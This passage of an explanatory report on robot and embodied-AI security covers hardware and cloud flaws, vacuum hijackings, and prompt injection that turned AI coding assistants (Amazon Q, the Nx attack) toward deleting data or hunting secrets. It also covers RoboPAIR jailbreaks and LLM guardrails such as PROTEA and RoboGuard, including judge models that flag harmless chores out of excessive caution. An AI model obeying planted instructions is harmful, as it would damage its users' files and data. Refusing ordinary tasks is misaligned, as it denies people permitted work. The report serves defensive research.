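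Nobody has publicly shown a chain of infections spreading through a group of robots. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a May 2026 report by the security company Recorded Future, therefore overstates the evidence when it lists robots infecting their neighbours and "forming physical botnets" among the things researchers have demonstrated.

A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose a hacked robot comes within range of c vulnerable robots, and takes over each one with probability p. The average number of robots it infects is:

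R = c × p

An outbreak tends to die out if R, the average number of robots that each compromised robot goes on to compromise, is below 1. A test with two robots in a room can show that p, the chance that the attack works on a nearby robot, is above zero. It can't measure c, the number of other robots each one comes near in everyday use. A G1 in a private home may never come near another one, so R would be close to zero even if the attack always worked. In a warehouse where each robot passes ten others, R would exceed 1 if the attack worked more than a tenth of the time.

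Laflamme's method needed the cloud service to unlock a new key for each robot, so Unitree's ownership check in July stopped that form of spread. UniPwn would have been harder to stop because the same keys worked on every robot and the attack did not depend on Unitree's servers. Each vulnerable robot would have needed its own update.

### A patrol robot that could lock out its operator

Not all the affected robots are consumer or research products. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory of 27 July, covers three missing protections in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app:

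- **No login.** Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and send commands, including the emergency stop.
- **No proper check on who joins a session.** Someone with a modified app could connect alongside the real operator without being noticed, watch the video and partly control the robot.
- **No protection for messages between the operator and the robot.** An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, take over and prevent the operator from regaining control.

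All three flaws require access to a local network, so an attacker could not use them over the internet. The robot's Wi-Fi presumably has a password, but because of the first flaw, that password may be the only barrier between an outsider and the controls.

The third flaw is probably the most dangerous, because an operator who saw the robot behaving strangely would try to stop it through the app, and the attacker could already have cut that connection. A stop button on the robot itself might still work if it did not rely on the app and someone could reach it safely.

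INCIBE's advisory reports no exploitation of these flaws and lists no fix. When Modern Robotics & A.I. checked the advisory in December, the wording about the fix was the same. The advisory also does not describe how the three researchers who found the flaws tested them, so it is better evidence of what the app failed to check than of how easily someone could take over a robot on patrol.

ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in the Vision 60, published through INCIBE in October 2025 with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

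### What 1.5 million serial numbers mean

A flaw in a cloud service can expose far more robots to attack than a Bluetooth flaw. Shark's robot vacuums prove their identity to the company's cloud service with a digital certificate. In July 2026, a researcher using the name tokay0 disclosed that the permissions on these certificates were too broad. An attacker could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud, where the service runs.

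In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State attributes the mistake to confusing authentication with authorisation. The service checked that a vacuum was genuine but did not properly limit what the vacuum was allowed to control. Unitree's cloud service had a similar flaw, because it accepted a valid account without checking which robot belonged to that account.

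The researcher tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought, taking control of a second one and watching live video from its camera. On suitable models, an attacker could also have obtained the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* adds that he monitored one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 (44%) gave a reply associated with the command function.

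Those serial numbers show only that the vacuums were communicating with the service, not that they had been hacked. The replies are stronger evidence of exposure, because tokay0 took them to mean that a vacuum had the function he had used in his attack. About 674,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many machines in that region might have been exposed, but he showed he could control fewer than ten. CyberInsider's headline describes millions of Shark vacuums as vulnerable, which goes beyond what he tested or counted in that one region.

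SharkNinja, the manufacturer, took more than four months to fix the flaw. The researcher reported it on 1 March. In early July the company promised a completion date by the 10th but did not provide one. He published his findings on 13 July, and SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July through its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. The company later told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against customers.

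A similar flaw in DJI's Romo vacuums went further by giving Sammy Azdoufal, who found it, data from other people's homes. In February 2026, DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). He could view their cameras and floor plans, and he showed a journalist that he could see the journalist's own vacuum at work. DJI fixed the flaw after he reported it. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) described another flaw Azdoufal had found, which exposed 13 million conversations and what appeared to be Energize Lab's whole active fleet.

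One mistake in a cloud service can expose thousands of robots to someone in another country, but the manufacturer can correct it for all of them at once. An attacker must be nearby to exploit a Bluetooth flaw, but the flaw may remain in any robot whose owner never installs the update.

### How much AI helps to find the flaws

Azdoufal was using an AI coding assistant to help him control his own vacuum with a video game controller when he found the DJI flaw by accident. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026) argues that this kind of help has fundamentally changed robot security. The study used an AI tool called CAI to look for flaws in three consumer robots. CAI was given only each product's name and access to the robot, and a person supervised the work.

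| Robot | Flaws reported | Main missing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | All the mowers shared one password for the company's server |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Any Bluetooth device in range could connect and send commands |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Any Bluetooth device in range could connect and send commands |

The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws as high or critical. One physical risk is that an attacker might be able to switch off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton's flaws by reading the app's code and did not confirm them with a working attack. They also did not confirm an error that might reverse the commands to the exoskeleton's motors.

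The best comparison in the paper does not support the researchers' wider claim that AI can find in hours what once took months of specialised research. A separate team of people examined the exoskeleton without leading with the AI tool and got similar results in about five hours. The paper also estimates that CAI made assessments three to five times faster, which would cut five hours to between 1 and 1.7 hours. This is a useful saving, but far smaller than a reduction from months to hours. The researchers accept that their times are not controlled measurements.

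They also have a commercial interest in the result. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and sells robot security, and the paper recommends AI-based defences. Laflamme was an outside collaborator. Another co-author works for the security company IOActive, and wrote in IOActive (2026) that the need for specialist knowledge was a thin barrier to hacking robots in 2017 and that this barrier "no longer exists". The CAI paper is weak evidence for that claim, because security specialists supervised the tool. A fair test would compare people without security experience who use CAI with a similar group who don't.

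Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given no hints, found 11 of 21 known past bugs in ordinary software, as well as new flaws in widely used programs. Many robots run the same kinds of software, which makes it more believable that AI can help find flaws in robots. Defenders can use AI tools too. CAI is open source, so a manufacturer could run it before selling a robot. Several of the 38 flaws were so basic that a routine check might have found them without AI.

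### The December 2026 count

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. The security company VicOne helped build it, so this source has a commercial link too. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first results, which use data up to 16 November.

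| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: an attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: possible over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: could have serious physical effects, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

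The first row includes drones and AI software, so 79.1% is not a figure for robots alone. Of the remaining flaws, only eight required someone to touch the machine. The other 229 presumably required the attacker to have some access to the computer already, or to get a user to open a file.

The group found confirmation of a fix for 49.8% of the robot records, but some of the others may also have been fixed. Unitree, for example, may have corrected the flaws in its new G1 firmware, which Laflamme has not checked. Still, 90% of the records for AI software had a confirmed fix, which suggests that robot makers are slower to fix flaws or worse at documenting their fixes.

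Readers might also want to know how many robot flaws were both open to anyone on the network and without a confirmed fix. The published totals only give a range. There were 167 of the first kind and 128 of the second among 255 records, so the overlap must be at least:

167 + 128 − 255 = 40

The number could be as high as 128. Its overlap with the 81 physically serious flaws could be anywhere from zero to 81. The group also stresses that the 81 reflect its own assessments, not proven attacks.

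Counting records is also a poor way to measure danger. One CVE record for UniPwn covers four robot models, while INCIBE assigned three CVE numbers to flaws in one version of one app. The DJI flaw gave one person access to nearly 7,000 machines, but it would count the same as a flaw in a laboratory prototype.

### What the counts leave out

None of these figures shows how often attackers use the flaws. "Not known to be exploited" means nobody has reported an attack, and an owner might not notice one, because software hidden on a robot could send out video while the robot kept working normally. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that one outside client had downloaded about 725 megabytes from Hookii's server over 49 days. They do not identify the client, which could have been an intruder or somebody working for the company.

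Readers also cannot use the figures to rank manufacturers. Suppose researchers find half of the 20 flaws in one company's robots and 5% of the 100 flaws in another's. The first company would have ten public records and the second only five, although the second company's robots had five times as many flaws. Legal duties to report flaws may make the records more complete, but they only cover flaws that someone has found.

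Unitree appears so often partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches told *IEEE Spectrum*. A few people also account for many of the findings. Makris found the Go1 service and later published UniPwn with Finisterre, Laflamme worked on both the G1 and the AI study, and Azdoufal found the flaws at DJI and Energize Lab. If they had bought different robots, the list of affected manufacturers would probably be quite different.

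## Recorded incidents, and what criminals would gain

In May 2024, strangers took control of robot vacuums in several American homes. They used the camera, speaker and remote control without having to manipulate an AI model. According to the manufacturer, they got in with reused passwords.

### The vacuums that shouted at their owners

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard snatches of what seemed to be a voice coming from his Ecovacs Deebot X2. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) says he opened the Ecovacs app and saw that somebody outside his household was using the live camera and the remote control. He restarted the vacuum, but the voice came back. Digital Trends reports that it sounded like a teenager yelling racial slurs, and that Swenson then switched the machine off. Deccan Herald describes two more cases, in which a hijacked vacuum chased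 a dog around its owner's home in Los Angeles and another shouted slurs in El Paso until someone unplugged it.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an intruder tries usernames and passwords stolen from other websites because many people reuse them. The company said it had found no sign that anyone had stolen the passwords from its own systems. It traced the login attempts to a single internet address in what it called an "unusual" location.

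A password should not have been enough, because a four-digit PIN also protected the video and remote control. But Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that a talk at a 2023 hacking conference had shown that only the app checked the PIN. Neither the robot nor Ecovacs' server did, so an intruder who bypassed the app's check did not need the PIN. Ecovacs told the Australian broadcaster ABC, which investigated the hijackings, that it had fixed this problem. It remains unclear how the intruders got past the PIN or how many vacuums they reached. ABC had earlier taken over an Ecovacs robot by Bluetooth, but the victims lived too far apart for a Bluetooth attack to be likely.

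The intruders logged in as the owner and used functions that the app gives every owner, without going through an AI model. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents still lists the case, as *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), because the vacuum uses AI to navigate. The entry is dated January 2025, eight months after the event, so a count of the monitor's entries by year would put the case in the wrong year.

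### Altered instructions in software assistants

The closest known cases of attackers changing an AI model's instructions involve AI coding assistants. In July 2025, an intruder tampered with one of these, Amazon's Q Developer. According to McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, the intruder added an instruction to delete data from customers' computers.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published its own account in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). An access token, a kind of password that programs use, had broader permissions than it should have. The intruder used it to add malicious code to the assistant's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The malicious code reached customers but did not run because it contained a syntax error. AWS says the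 code changed nothing on any customer's system. It replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

The syntax error prevented the damage, so nobody learned whether the assistant would have refused the order. According to BeyondMachines, the intruder contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", so they may not have minded that the attack did no damage.

The second case did cause harm. Nx is a popular tool for building software, which programmers install as a set of packages from a public library called npm. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of those packages. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, that the attackers stole a publishing token by exploiting a flaw in the project's automated workflows. The packages stayed online for about four hours by that account, or just over five according to *s1ngularity*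 (Kurmi, 2025), a report from the security company StepSecurity.

Once installed, the packages searched the victim's computer for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. They also prompted the victim's own AI assistants, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini, to help with the search. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the prompts in some packages specified particular kinds of secret, while those in others covered any interesting text file. StepSecurity considers this the first known case of attackers using programmers' AI assistants in this way.

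TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports more than 20,000 stolen files, spread over more than 1,400 public repositories (online project folders). Two days later, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the attackers used some of the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. These totals cover the whole attack and do not show how much the AI assistants contributed, because the malicious packages also searched without AI.

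At Amazon, the intruder altered the product the supplier shipped. In the Nx case, the assistants were genuine, but malicious software already on the computer gave them orders in the owner's place, much as the researchers did with RoboPAIR. Both attacks began with a stolen or misused publishing token, an ordinary security failure. Robot makers also build their products from software that others publish, so they depend on the same kind of token.

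### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web, using Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2–3 billion pages a month. The researchers first looked for phrases common in known attacks. Most of these early matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and finally checked the results by hand.

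Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to make summaries more accurate, promote a business over its rivals or keep AI programs off the site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. Most appeared to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking, and none of the categories involved robots.

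The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search also left out most social media and could only find attacks that used familiar phrases, so it may have missed the most capable attackers.

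### Injuries without a hijacker

Three news searches on 6 December 2026 found no case in which criminals changed a robot's AI instructions and someone got hurt. The searches did not cover the incident databases directly, so they could have missed a case that got little press coverage.

Robots have also hurt people by malfunctioning. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator during a demonstration in Chengdu and injured them. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked the engineer testing it. Neither entry mentions an attacker.

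A case in Cologne in October 2026 looks more like misuse than hijacking, because the people who allegedly directed the robot were the ones in charge of it. Police seized a humanoid that had allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl in the street (Associated Press, *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl*, ABC News, 2026). The suspects are the robot's presumed owner, who is 16, and a 19-year-old companion. Police said the two had filmed and streamed the incident. Investigators were still trying to establish whether someone had programmed the movements in advance or was controlling them live.

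A robot malfunction can easily be reported as an attack. In February 2025, a video spread of a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing 47 kg, lunging at spectators behind a barrier at a Chinese festival. Staff pulled it away and nobody was injured. Two accounts have "attacks" in their titles: NDTV's *AI Robot Attacks Crowd At China Festival* and OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*. The organisers called it a "robotic failure", and OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* reports that Unitree blamed a program setting or a sensor error. Unitree had an interest in how the incident was explained, but there is no evidence that anyone hacked the robot.

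The accounts disagree on when and where this happened. NDTV gives 9 February in Tianjin, in the north-east, and OODA Loop gives 6 February. ScienceAlert places the festival in Taishan, in the southern province of Guangdong, and describes an argument over whether the robot had attacked a woman or tripped. It adds that such robots are often remotely controlled.

The OECD entry, which has an AI-written summary, lists physical injury among the types of harm but also records that no injury was reported. Counting incidents by harm label and title would therefore misclassify this fault as an attack that injured someone. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official views.

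### What a hijacker could gain

Criminals already use robots, but the police evidence is mainly about robots they own rather than robots they have hijacked. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a December 2025 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, which identifies 2022 as the year when organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on land and in water. According to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, drone pilots have also been selling their services online, which Europol calls "crime-at-a-distance". A smuggler who needs a drone can buy one or hire a pilot, and either is more dependable than hijacking someone else's drone.

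Europol's report also considers hijacking, but only as a possibility. In *Europol Warns*, van der Hoeven describes the report as a set of plausible scenarios for policymakers, and To Vima mentions one in which hackers gain access to robots that care for vulnerable people. These scenarios are useful for planning, but they are not evidence that such an attack has happened.

Spying is probably the best reason to hijack someone else's robot. The Shark and DJI flaws could have given an intruder live video from inside people's homes. A hacked security camera would often serve the same purpose, though it can't move to another room. A factory's layout and production methods could be valuable to a competitor, and Recorded Future rates this kind of theft as a high risk for businesses. It also cites research which found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes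 without its operator's knowledge. Whoever runs such servers could collect that data without hacking the robot.

A robot on a company's network could also give an intruder a way into the finance department's computers. Recorded Future rates fraud by this route as a high risk too, but deceiving an employee by email is usually simpler.

Getting into a building is a less convincing motive for hijacking a robot. A robot that can open doors would be useful to burglars, but most of them can force a door or window without learning anything about robots. A hijacking would make more sense at a well-guarded site, but few such sites are likely to let a robot control the doors without other checks.

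Extortion offers criminals a clearer way to make money. A warehouse that relies on robots loses income while they stand still, so its owner might pay to get them moving again. Ransomware gangs can already stop a warehouse by locking its ordinary computers, using methods they know well. But if a robot has behaved dangerously, the owner may have to withdraw all the robots until someone finds out why. In Recorded Future's fictional example, a munitions factory removes 100 robots and stops production for weeks.

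Sabotage gives an ordinary thief nothing to sell. It would suit a rival company, a hostile state or an angry employee, who might already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. Someone who wants to injure a particular person has simpler methods, and would need a sufficiently powerful robot to be near that person at the right moment. But using a robot would let the attacker act from a distance, and investigators might blame a fault.

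For most of these purposes, taking over the robot's computer or cloud account would be more dependable than persuading its AI model. Manipulating the model is most useful to someone who can speak to the robot or show it a sign but lacks the skill or access to hack it.

Profit also explains little about the attacks so far. Nobody has reported that the Ecovacs intruders made any money. The Amazon intruder wanted to embarrass the company, and many of the web pages Google found were jokes or experiments. Only the Nx attackers were clearly after things they could sell. People who attack for fun or attention may well choose a robot because it moves and talks.

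Recorded Future forecasts that a major incident involving AI-controlled machines is "almost certain" within the next decade. The forecast is broad, since a long factory shutdown, an injury or a serious case of spying would each count. If "almost certain" means 95%, the forecast implies a constant yearly chance of about 26% (1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.95). That rate is plausible if robot numbers grow quickly, but the forecast is still a judgement by a company that sells security intelligence and recommends its own product in the same report. The company calls the Ecovacs case an early indicator, but that case is better evidence for a forecast of more stolen accounts than for a forecast of manipulated AI.

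### How much the lack of cases proves

Suppose N robots operate for a year and each has a small chance λ of suffering a hijacking. Suppose also that a share d of hijackings becomes public, which requires someone to notice the attack, identify it correctly and report it. The expected number of public cases is N × λ × d, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−Nλd). That chance falls below 5% only when Nλd exceeds 3, so a year without any cases shows, at 95% confidence, only that:

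λ < 3 / (N × d)

With 10,000 robots and perfect reporting, the hijacking rate λ could be as high as 0.03% per robot per year. If only one hijacking in ten became public, it could be 0.3%, and a million robots with the same risk could suffer 3,000 hijackings a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the real upper limit is probably loose too, because few robots that take orders through a language model are in everyday use. There are already recorded hijackings of robot vacuums, which people own in the millions.

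The value of d depends on the harm. A robot that injured someone in public would almost certainly make the news, as the Cologne case did within days. The lack of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence that hijackers have not been injuring people in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence that they have not been spying, because the victim may never discover it.

News reports can also give the wrong cause for an injury. Amazon could trace the tampering through its source code and name the affected version. But if a robot obeyed a sign and kept no record of it, and someone then removed the sign, the robot's movement would look like a fault.

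Companies have reasons to say little about attacks. AWS first acknowledged the Q tampering on 23 July 2025, and BeyondMachines describes the company's initial response as opaque. In its early statement, AWS described "an attempt" to alter the code, although the altered code had already gone out to customers. PC Gamer reports that in August 2024 Ecovacs told customers they did not need to "worry excessively" about separate flaws researchers had found in its robots. By then Ecovacs had investigated the May hijackings, which became widely known only in October.

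In each of the three main cases, the attackers also drew attention to themselves. The Ecovacs intruders shouted through the speaker, the Amazon intruder went to a journalist, and the Nx attackers put stolen data in public repositories. Swenson opened his Ecovacs app because he heard a noise. If the intruder had only watched through the camera, Swenson might not have checked the app.

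## Trials of checks on a robot's plans and orders

The filter in the RIPA experiments checked messages on their way into the robot's planner. A guardrail can also check the plan that comes out, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack. A jailbreak, a hostile sign and a backdoor like MuTRAP's attack the planner in different ways, but each has to produce a harmful plan before the robot does anything harmful. This approach needs a written plan, so it doesn't suit a robot that runs on a VLA alone.

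The main difficulty is telling harmful plans from harmless ones. Some researchers use a second model to assess each plan, and others test it against formal rules. Both methods can miss a physically safe plan that nobody with authority asked for, so a newer design separately checks whether the plan was authorized.

### Detergent in the coffee maker

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses a second model. One example is a ten-action plan in which the robot walks to the kitchen, picks up detergent, pours it into a drinking glass and puts the detergent back. The robot then takes the glass to the coffee maker and pours the contents in.

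Someone who saw only the last action would think the robot was filling the machine with water. The earlier pour is odd, but the robot might be about to clean something. The danger is clear only if one remembers what is in the glass, and an attacker can make that harder to remember by putting unrelated chores between the two pours.

PROTEA deals with this in four steps:

1. It removes objects that have nothing to do with the plan from the description of the scene, so that the judging model has less to read.
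2. The judge, an LLM, receives the next action, the current scene, the actions so far and a list of what the robot can do. It labels the action malicious or not malicious.
3. If the action passes, another LLM call works out what it changes and updates the scene. After the first pour, the record should show detergent in the glass.
4. The process repeats for each action. If the judge labels one malicious, the robot halts. In practice, the planner then tries again with extra constraints.

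When the robot reaches the second pour, the judge can read what is in the glass instead of inferring it from a long history.

The prompts on the *PROTEA* project page show that the step-by-step judge is never given the operator's order. This should make the judge harder to jailbreak, since a jailbreak is usually written into the order. But it also means the judge can't tell whether the operator wanted an action. If the robot throws away a phone, for example, that could be sabotage or something the owner asked for.

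### What six judges missed

To test the guardrail, Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset called HarmPlan. They took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. They inserted these behaviours into harmless plans. In the easy cases, the harmful actions came together at the beginning or end of the plan, while in the hard cases at least five harmless actions separated them.

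The researchers first gave six models the full scene description and asked them to judge each plan as a whole. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the model flagged.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.924 | 0.787 |
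| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.914 | 0.532 |
| Phi-4 | 0.903 | 0.507 |

All six models had a precision of at least 0.90, but Phi-4 and Mixtral missed nearly half of the malicious plans. A model's size was a poor predictor of how many it would find. GPT-4o-mini, a lightweight model, found 94%, while Mixtral, one of the larger open models, found 53%. The researchers suspect that the better judges had more training in safety and step-by-step reasoning, but they could not check how the companies had trained the models.

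Removing irrelevant objects from what the three weaker judges read raised their recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and the full step-by-step method helped further. The three stronger judges gained almost nothing in recall and lost a lot of precision. Grok-3-mini's precision fell from 0.929 to 0.689, and its recall from 0.955 to 0.946.

Altaweel and colleagues blame excessive caution. When these models saw one action at a time, they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, for throwing away clean towels, and for switching on a light after switching off another. There is also a simpler reason to expect more false alarms, which is that a step-by-step judge has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, it will stop about 18% of harmless ten-action plans:

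1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The researchers recommend either method for the stronger models, but their results favour judging the whole plan. That also takes only one model call, while PROTEA takes about two per action. The main exception may be plans that dispose of important belongings, such as keys or a wallet. These were the hardest for all six models to detect, and following the scene step by step helped.

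These tests show how well a model can spot a harmful plan when it has an accurate description of the scene. Nobody attacked a planner to produce the plans or tried to deceive the judge. The team also ran a malicious plan on a physical arm, which threw away a container of medicine hidden in a box. This demonstrated the danger but did not test the guardrail.

### How many alarms would be false

The judge's precision of 0.902 in HarmPlan means that about nine in ten of its alarms were real. Precision was that high because almost half the plans were malicious. In a home or warehouse, nearly all plans would be harmless, so the same judge's precision would be much lower.

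The project page gives a total of 1,438 plans. If the 750 original plans are the harmless ones, 688 are malicious. For GPT-4o-mini, judging whole plans:

- malicious plans flagged: 0.940 × 688 ≈ 647
- all plans flagged: 647 ÷ 0.902 ≈ 717
- harmless plans flagged: 717 − 647 = 70
- false-alarm rate: 70 ÷ 750 ≈ 9.4%

The exact split matters little, since equal numbers of harmless and malicious plans would give about 10%.

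Suppose one plan in 10,000 is an attack. In 10,000 plans, the judge would raise about 940 false alarms (9,999 × 0.094) and have a 94% chance of catching the attack. Roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. A household that gave its robot 20 orders a day would see about two false alarms a day and one attack every 500 days. Most people would probably have stopped reading the warnings by then.

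The same calculation shows what step-by-step judging cost the stronger models:

| Judge | False alarms, whole plan | False alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3% | 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 7% | 39% |

If one plan in 10,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0094%, a thousandth of GPT-4o-mini's, for half of the alarms to be real. To show this at 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 32,000 harmless plans without a false alarm, and HarmPlan contains 750 harmless plans.

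The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless plans the testers choose. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o blocked every unsafe task but also 48% of the safe ones. False alarms may still be less of a nuisance than the totals suggest. A judge that flags throwing away towels will probably do so every time, and an owner could approve that chore once. A false alarm is also less disruptive if the planner can find another way to do the job without involving a person.

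### Rules for the place the robot is in

Another way to check a plan is to compare it with rules. Software cannot enforce a rule as vague as "do not harm people", and a precise rule such as "stay out of room 12" works only in the building it was written for. RoboGuard, the guardrail Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses an LLM to turn vague rules into precise ones. Its developers include members of the team behind RoboPAIR.

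Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a description of what the robot can do. As the robot moves about, it builds a map of places and objects. An LLM reads the map and writes specific rules for it, with reasons. If the map shows a person beside region 3, for example, the LLM might write:

always not (go to region 3)

This is a statement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must or must never happen over time. The LLM doesn't see the operator's order, so a jailbreak in the order can't make it leave out a rule.

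Ordinary software then combines all the rules and checks each action in the robot's plan against them. If the plan satisfies the rules, it goes ahead unchanged. If it breaks one, RoboGuard produces a replacement that complies. The researchers say the replacement follows the original plan as far as possible, but in their published algorithm, a conflict makes the software return the safety rules in place of the plan, which is closer to vetoing the plan than editing it.

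The researchers prove that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies the rules. The plan is therefore only as safe as the rules the LLM has written. If the LLM doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool, the software will correctly enforce rules that don't cover hammers.

### What attackers could do if they knew the rules

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a planner that used GPT-4o, with general rules about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. They took the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR experiments, worded each one ten ways, and ran every version in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. In the last four rows, RoboPAIR could revise its orders after seeing how the guardrail responded.

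| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful order | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Order in a ready-made disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without the guardrail | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told only whether the plan passed | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the specific rules | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, shown both | – | 5.2% |

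The main result, a fall from 92.3% to 2.3%, is a large improvement. The test against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence is more reassuring, because many defences work only until an attacker studies them. That knowledge roughly doubled the attacker's success rate but left it low. The attacker could see the rules but could not change them.

In one group of settings, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the LLM reasoned before writing the rules and 12.8% of the time when it didn't. Without reasoning and with more random output, the figure rose to 25.7%.

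On a physical Jackal robot, all 35 RoboPAIR attacks worked without RoboGuard and none did with it, though 35 failures are still consistent with a true success rate of about 8%. In one trial, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. Its map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and blocked the collision. This depended on the robot recognising the person, and the researchers acknowledge that RoboGuard would fail if the map were badly corrupted.

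Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) complain in *RoboJailBench* that tests of robot defences have measured blocked attacks and neglected safe commands. This is slightly unfair to RoboGuard, whose developers did try safe tasks and found that it interfered with none of them. But those tasks were easy, such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit, and few came near anything a rule would forbid. *RoboJailBench* is more demanding because it pairs each harmful order with a harmless one for the same scene, so a guardrail can't score well by blocking everything that involves, say, a robot arm near a person.

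Designers also have to choose rules that suit the job. A construction robot may have to enter hazardous areas, and a rescue robot can't give much weight to privacy when looking for casualties. Ravichandran and colleagues tested separate rules for each job. RoboPAIR succeeded 97.5% of the time without the guardrail and 2.5% with it, and the safe tasks still worked.

### Weaker results from other teams

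RoboGuard performed much worse when Wang and colleagues attached it to their simulated household robot in October 2026. It did not flag 82% of attacks. The harmful result occurred in 24% of attacks, compared with 48% without a guardrail. For RoboPAIR attacks alone, RoboGuard reduced this rate from 50% to 29%, a far smaller improvement than its developers had reported.

The averages are also hard to reconcile. If RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacks, its interventions could have reduced harm by at most 18 percentage points, but harm fell by 24 points. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps differences between runs or in how the planner behaved with the guardrail attached. The halving of harm may therefore overstate RoboGuard's effect.

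The type of robot probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The robot in the original trials could drive, map an area, look at things and answer questions, so a rule against approaching a place or object was often enough. The household robot had 17 skills. Fire, poisoning and electric shock often depend on what a robot combines, and a rule about where it may go doesn't prevent dangerous combinations.

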